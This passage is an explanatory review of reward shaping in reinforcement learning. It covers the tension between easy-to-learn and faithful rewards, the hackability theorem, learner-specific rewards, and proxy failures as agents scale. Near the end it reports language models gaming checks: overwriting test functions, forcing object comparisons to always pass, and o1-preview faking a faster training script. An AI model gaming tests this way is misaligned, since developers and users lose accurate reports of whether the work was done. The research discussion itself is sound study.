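The switch usually helped, by up to 5%, but with eight qubits and 100 attempts, the agent trained only on distance did better. The distance reward mostly made the circuits slightly longer. It did not lead to specification gaming here, since both agents completed their circuits.

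Many quantum computers allow gates only between certain pairs of qubits. For these computers, the researchers switched away from the distance reward after 80% of the training, and the circuits then became 9% to 15% shorter on average. They did not train a comparison agent on the distance reward alone, so some of this improvement may have come from the additional training rather than the switch.

The plain reward also differs slightly from the intended objective. It is the same for a long circuit as for a short one, so any preference for short circuits must come from elsewhere in training, such as discounting.

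### A bonus for varied correct answers

A model that always tries the same approach is unlikely to solve a problem on which that approach fails. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DIVER, which adds a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the same group. One version measures difference by how little the wording overlaps, and another by the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer.

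Variety is easier to produce than correctness, especially on hard problems, so Hu and colleagues added three safeguards. They capped the bonus, reduced its weight during training and gave it only for correct answers. To test the last rule, they trained some models with a bonus for all answers and others with a bonus only for wrong ones. Those models earned the bonus by writing longer and longer answers, and their test results got much worse. A penalty for length stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy.

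When the researchers combined the two measures of variety and gave the bonus only to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 points on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a GRPO model adjusted to encourage exploration. On three benchmarks from other fields, the scores were 58.8 and 55.2, respectively.

Hu and colleagues claim that the bonus is a form of potential-based shaping and therefore leaves the best policies unchanged. But by their own calculation, the bonuses for an answer of T tokens add up to

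γ^T d(answer),

where d measures how different the finished answer is from the others. This is the leftover term that has to be zero at the end of an attempt for the guarantee to hold, and here it varies from answer to answer. If it were zero, there would be no bonus left to encourage variety.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers ensures that a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a correct one, but the bonus can still favor a less accurate style. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1. A varied style is correct 90% of the time and gets a bonus of 0.1 when correct, while a uniform style is correct 95% of the time and gets no bonus. The varied style has an average reward of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the uniform one. A smaller bonus makes this less likely. If the bonus is halved, the varied style's average falls to 0.945, below that of the uniform style.

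The restriction also means that the bonus doesn't directly help when every attempt at a problem fails. It can help with such problems only if the variety it encourages on easier ones makes a first success more likely.

### Solving a task by reading its rules

A better learner makes changes to the reward less necessary. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave simulated tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the model GPT-6 Astra. The agent read the simulator's source code, wrote a program that chose the actions, then tested and revised it. The language model's parameters did not change, and the finished program ran without the model.

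One task, DoorKey, requires an agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and gives a reward only at the end. The results show how much it depends on the learner whether such a task is learnable in practice:

| Method | Steps in the simulator to reach 80% success on DoorKey |
|---|---|
| DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | Never, with a budget of 10 million |
| DreamerV3, which also learns to predict its environment | 400,000 |
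| Coding agent | 1,789 |

The researchers also compared dense and sparse rewards directly, and removed the shaping terms from the source code the agent could read. In four battle scenarios from the game StarCraft, a standard algorithm for teams of agents had won up to 95% of its battles with dense rewards and none with sparse ones. The coding agent's programs won every battle in three of the four scenarios with sparse rewards. In a simulated moon landing, they landed almost every time.

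The agent did less well in the fourth scenario, where eight soldiers fight nine. Its win rate there was 85% with dense rewards and 56% with sparse ones. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were only three runs with each type of reward, and the results with dense rewards varied widely. Dense rewards may still help a strong learner on some tasks.

The agent also solved DoorKey every time without access to the source code, using only a description of the task, the public documentation and feedback from its tests. A learner that can read the task description does not have to stumble on a reward to discover the goal. The agent may also have known these public benchmarks from its training data, and deleting the shaping terms from the files would not remove that knowledge.

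Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting simulator steps leaves out the compute used to run the coding agent. They also found that the agent was less competitive on tasks requiring precise continuous control, and they warn that its programs may be unreliable if the source code doesn't match the real environment.

### When better learners find old flaws

All of these methods keep any faults in the original reward. Hindsight replay, practice tasks and nearby starting points can make real successes easier to reach, but also false ones, such as the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack.

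A coding agent that can read the simulator's source may not have to find such a fault by chance, because the source includes the code that determines what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues do not report any exploits of this kind. But they judged the programs by the benchmarks' own scores, and those scores alone could not reveal a program that exploited a faulty check.

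## Whether ease of learning and faithfulness conflict in general

The idea that ease of learning conflicts with faithfulness can mean at least three things:

- No reward can be both easy to learn from and faithful to the intended objective.
- Such rewards exist, but designers often lack the knowledge to write one.
- In practice, developers who make a reward easier to learn from tend to make it less faithful.

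In ordinary tasks with discounted rewards, an objective can be both easy to learn and faithful. A designer who knew the optimal value function could use it as the potential in potential-based shaping. This would give the agent useful feedback at each step without changing which policies are best. The exceptions are logical requirements without a deadline, for which no algorithm can guarantee a good policy. However, a theorem about proxies seems to imply that ease of learning and faithfulness conflict in all tasks.

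### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the return on one can never lower the return on the other. Ties do not count as disagreements.

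In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more reward than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than both together.

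These unhackable proxies depend on the robot never acting at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all random policies are possible, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards, which are the same at every step, but the theorem also allows equivalent ones, such as a task's reward with and without potential-based shaping. The shaping rewards alone are trivial, because they add up to the same amount for every policy.

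### Why small differences are enough

The condition is so strict because returns are linear in visit counts. To calculate a policy's return, we multiply the reward for each action in each state by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, and add up the results. So if an agent follows one policy 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, its return is 30% of the first policy's return plus 70% of the second's.

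Suppose the intended objective is to clean all ten rooms of a house, and a dense reward pays 0.1 for each clean room:

| Policy | Chance that all ten rooms are clean | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all ten rooms | 1 | 1 |
| Clean six rooms | 0 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean all ten rooms 30% of the time, otherwise do nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two measures never rank the first three policies in opposite orders, since the dense reward only separates two policies that both fail. But they do once we add a mixture of the best policy and the worst. Cleaning six rooms earns twice as much dense reward as the mixture, although it never achieves the goal.

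The same is true of every mixture that succeeds less than 60% of the time. To avoid all these disagreements, the dense reward would have to give no reward for six clean rooms, and then it would no longer be dense. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by rewarding the six clean rooms and subtracting that reward before the episode ends.

An agent needs memory to choose a policy at the start and stick to it, so Skalse and colleagues give another proof for agents without memory. It uses the fact that small changes in action probabilities can shift the visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Suppose two rewards both give 1 for a visit to the kitchen, but for a visit to the attic the first gives 1 and the second gives 1.1. A change that adds 10 visits to the attic and removes 10.5 from the kitchen lowers the first return by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5.

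The theorem also holds for the set of all policies close to the best and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because these sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. But any finite set of policies with different visit counts, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent.

### What follows for dense rewards

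A dense reward that must never mislead an agent with random policies therefore has to rank all policies exactly as the intended objective does. Having the same best policy is not enough. Stacking was still the best policy under Popov and colleagues' reward for the robot arm, but an arm that held on to its brick earned more than one that tried to stack it and usually failed.

The theorem does not apply only to dense rewards, because the definition is symmetric. If the owner would rather have six clean rooms every day than all ten on 30% of days, the all-or-nothing reward is the misleading one.

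An agent will not necessarily exploit a hackable reward. The definition of hackability treats trivial and disastrous disagreements alike, and it includes policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They suggest that future work measure how large the disagreements are and how likely training is to encounter them. Their results also cover only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

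### Rewards chosen for a limited learner

A designer ultimately cares about the policy that the agent learns, which may be far from the best one. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), the researchers therefore defined an optimal reward by its results:

1. Choose a learning algorithm, a set of environments and a set of candidate rewards.
2. Train the algorithm on each candidate in a sample of the environments.
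3. Score its behaviour over its whole lifetime by the designer's own measure, which plays no part in the training.
4. Select the candidate with the highest average score.

They applied this to the Hungry Thirsty puzzle, trying 3,240 rewards on a learner that ran for 75,000 steps. The designer's measure was again the number of steps without hunger. The sparse reward matched this measure, but the learner did very poorly with it. The best reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither.

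The small extra penalty for thirst was the useful part. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty, and performance peaked when it was 0.04. Larger penalties kept the agent from eating. P25, the participant in Booth and colleagues' study whose reward would lead an ideal agent to drink forever, had chosen a penalty of 1.3.

In that later study, all the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward. The difference supports the idea that the best reward depends on the learner, although the two studies also used different grids and training lengths.

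*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this idea by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. A simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but reaching one could take up to eight steps. A bird that planned only three steps ahead often found no plan that reached a worm, so it moved at random.

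The researchers added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. An action last taken there c steps ago earned 1 − 1/c, multiplied by a weight. This encouraged the bird to search systematically. At intermediate planning depths, the bird ate many more worms with this reward, sometimes as many as a bird that planned two steps further with only the reward for eating. The added reward made no difference when the bird did not plan, because it then acted at random. It also did not help when the bird could plan eight steps ahead and already behaved optimally.

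In a second experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but could not see a worm until it stood on it, or remember where it had already looked:

| Agent | Steps per worm eaten |
|---|---|
| Planner rewarded only for eating | About 116,000 |
| Random movement | About 167 |
| Planner with the best altered reward | About 13 |
| Planner that also tracks where the worm might be | About 9 |

The best altered reward had a weight of 0.989 for neglected actions and only 0.147 for eating. It looked unfaithful, but by the designer's measure it was thousands of times better than the faithful reward.

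The two papers' rewards might lead an ideal agent to behave differently. Under the best reward in the Hungry Thirsty puzzle, an agent that stayed at the water would lose 0.01 at every step, whereas eating gives at least 0.5, so even a perfect learner would have good reason to fetch food. The bird's reward comes mostly from variety. A perfect planner might therefore spend its time on neglected actions and eat only when eating fitted into its rotation, though this is an inference, not a result of the experiment.

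*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) concludes that designers of limited agents may want to consider rewards that change the optimal policy. This is a serious objection to requiring that rewards preserve the optimal policy, since that guarantee is of little use to an agent that will never find it. But the objection justifies an altered reward only for the learner on which someone has tested it, and only if the designer can measure the real result.

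### Looking less far ahead

A designer can also make a task easier by shortening the agent's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. A lower discount factor does this, but it can cause the agent to ignore a distant goal. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed replacing the missing foresight with a guess, h(s), of how much reward the agent can expect from each state. A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how much the agent relies on it. The agent trains on the reward

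r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

with a discount factor of λγ instead of γ. When λ is 1, this is the original task. When λ is 0, the agent considers only the next step and relies on the guess for everything after it.

Suppose a reward of 1 is one step to the left and a reward of 3 is eight steps to the right. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going right is better, since it is worth 3 × 0.9⁷ = 1.43 and going left is worth 1. If the designer halves γ to 0.45, the value of going right falls to about 0.01, so the agent goes left.

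Now suppose the agent looks only one step ahead but has the guess. Going left is worth 1, and going right is worth 0.9 times the guess for the next state. The correct guess there is 1.59, which again gives 1.43. The agent correctly goes right if the guess is above 1.11, so the guess can be up to 30% too low. If it is any lower, the agent quickly learns to go left, which is the wrong choice.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return on the original task is the sum of regret, which comes from solving the easier task imperfectly, and bias, which comes from solving the easier task instead of the original one. A smaller λ makes regret easier to reduce with limited experience, but it can increase the bias if the guess is poor. The bias disappears if the guess equals the optimal value function or differs from it by the same amount in every state.

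Small errors can matter, since the upper bound on the bias is

(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

times the largest error in the guess, after the best constant correction. With γ = 0.99, that factor is about 35 when λ is 0.95, and 10,000 when λ is 0. These are worst cases, and typical errors may do much less harm.

The method normally raises λ towards 1 during training, so the agent finishes on the original task. In a robot-arm task with a sparse reward, the method learned much faster than a standard algorithm, which struggled, as did potential-based shaping. The researchers suggest that shaping helped less because the agent still had to plan over the full horizon and because the algorithm was sensitive to changes in the size of rewards.

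A simulated hopping robot performed best when λ stayed near 0.95 throughout. Performance fell when λ was above 0.98, even though this made the task closer to the original. So within a fixed training budget, a permanently biased objective gave better results on the original measure than a more faithful one. The researchers had tuned λ for this robot, and a higher value might work better in a longer run.

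### How much a designer has to know

The claim that designers often lack the knowledge to reconcile ease of learning with faithfulness is better supported than the claim that the two can't be reconciled. A designer who has the ideal potential, which is also the ideal guess for Cheng and colleagues' method, has practically solved the task. Searching for a good reward by trial also takes a lot of computation. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes that Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search does not scale and that computing the optimal reward remains a major challenge.

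But a rough guess can be enough. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a row of ten cells, whose discount factor they halved to make it short-sighted. The agent recovered the best policy when its guess came from the returns of an agent that moved at random, because those returns followed a similar trend to the optimal ones. It failed to do so when the guess came from a short-sighted agent's returns, even though that agent earned more than the random one from the starting cell.

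Theory also shows that guidance can reduce the experience an agent needs without lowering its final performance. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) proved this for particular shaped rewards and algorithms that explore through novelty. In the combination lock, for example, a potential that counts the correct presses so far would let the agent learn the buttons one at a time. The designer doesn't have to know the combination, but the lock has to reveal whether each press is correct.

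For many real tasks, nobody has a measure of progress that stays accurate as the agent learns. A test suite measures how many tests a program passes, but not how close the program is to a correct solution. Finding an accurate measure is therefore harder than making rewards frequent.

### When the learner improves

A better learner needs less help from an altered reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. But they chose a new reward for each planning depth, so their experiment does not show how a strong planner would behave with a reward chosen for a weak planner. If a developer improves the learner but keeps the altered reward, that reward may stop helping and still have the same faults.

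*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of how stronger optimisation can magnify such faults. It splits a learned reward into true acceptability, q, and an irrelevant feature, s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where α measures how well the reward matches what people want. Suppose α is 0.7 and a language model can produce these kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | q | s | Reward |
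|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Sound | 45% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Showy | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |

A standard form of training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The setting β controls how strongly a penalty holds the model near its starting point, so a smaller β allows more optimisation. The example then gives the following averages:

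| β | Average reward | Share of acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.32 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 50% |

At first, the model improves by replacing poor answers with sound ones. With more optimisation, it replaces sound answers with showy ones, and quality falls while the reward keeps rising. A developer who stopped at β = 0.1 would have good evidence that the reward worked. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that true performance also rises and then falls when a proxy steers a model's answers after training.

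Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experimental test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured the true reward separately.

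| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Right factors, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same goal | 4 | 3 |
| Measurement in only part of the area | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five failures, the true reward fell sharply once the networks passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars instead of the average journey time. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so highway traffic did not have to slow down.

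In an invented example, ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all eleven drive at 18 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp indefinitely, the other ten drive at 20, and the average across all eleven is 200/11, or about 18.2. The average speed is therefore slightly higher when one driver never gets home.

In most cases, the proxies were clearly positively correlated with the true reward, even among attempts by the trained agents, so they were not obviously bad. But this correlation reflects behaviour an agent already shows, so it may not hold for a strategy that only a more capable agent will find.

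More capable agents did not always earn less true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start. The table lists another Riverraid proxy as harmless because larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training did. The effect of added capability can therefore depend on whether it comes from a larger network or longer training.

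The number of failures also depends on the choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the added cost of treatment outweighed the health benefit under their true reward. A patient who could afford the insulin might give cost less weight and not consider the result a failure.

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty proxies and did not test whether the true rewards were hard to learn from. Their agents were also specialised networks from several years ago, so the experiment shows a mechanism but not how often it occurs in current systems. The evidence from recent language models is more mixed. In the GPU-kernel project Kevin, the larger model did more of the real work than the smaller one but still took shortcuts.

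### How far the cases support a general pattern

The claim that developers usually sacrifice faithfulness rests largely on collections of failures, which cannot be used to estimate how often shaping goes wrong. Krakovna and colleagues gathered about 60 examples, but how worrying that number is depends on whether they came from 100 projects or 100,000, and nobody collects the cases in which an agent received a shaping reward and learned the task.

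The collections would also contain many shaped rewards even if shaping did not make gaming more likely. In Booth and colleagues' survey, 15 of 24 practitioners had shaped their most recent reward. If that share were typical and gaming were equally common with and without shaping, about 62% of the recorded cases would involve shaped rewards.

Research papers probably have the opposite bias. Researchers presenting a new reward have reason to describe the version that worked, and they may leave out the failures that came before it. Popov and colleagues' account of the flipped brick is useful because it includes such failures.

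A direct test would train the same learner on the same task with and without the change that makes the objective easier to learn, then measure real success. The few studies that do this have mixed results. Partial credit led one model to print a fixed string, made little difference to several others, and helped a video model solve puzzles it had not learned from full solutions alone. These results do not support a general rule that denser rewards are less faithful, though the tasks are too few and too different to estimate how often they are.

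Models can game sparse rewards too. The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* lists ways language models have satisfied pass/fail checks without doing the task. Some overwrote the test functions, and one trick changed how a program compares two objects so that they always counted as equal. In an experiment by the evaluation organisation METR, the model o1-preview had to make a training script run faster without changing what it did. After several failed attempts, the model replaced the training with a copy of the reference model plus random noise.

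The post also distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. The two can coincide, since a faulty training reward can teach a model to cheat. But task gaming can also arise when the training labels are perfect, or from documents about cheating. Cheating on a test therefore does not prove that a model's developers trained it on a bad reward, let alone that they altered the reward to make it learnable.

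In their survey, Yang and colleagues take a firmer view of shaping, arguing that each added reward term creates "a new surface that the policy can potentially exploit" and that sparse rewards are harder to game because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. They give no data comparing the two, but the argument is plausible because each term relies on its own measurement, which may be faulty, as with the wrongly placed height sensor in the brick-stacking task. They recommend developing shaping and protection against gaming together.

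However, the number of terms is only a rough guide to the risk. A potential-based term adds no incentive to abandon the best policy, and a single sparse check can still contain a serious flaw. The size of a term also matters, because the agent has less incentive to fake progress when the bonus for it is much smaller than the reward for success.
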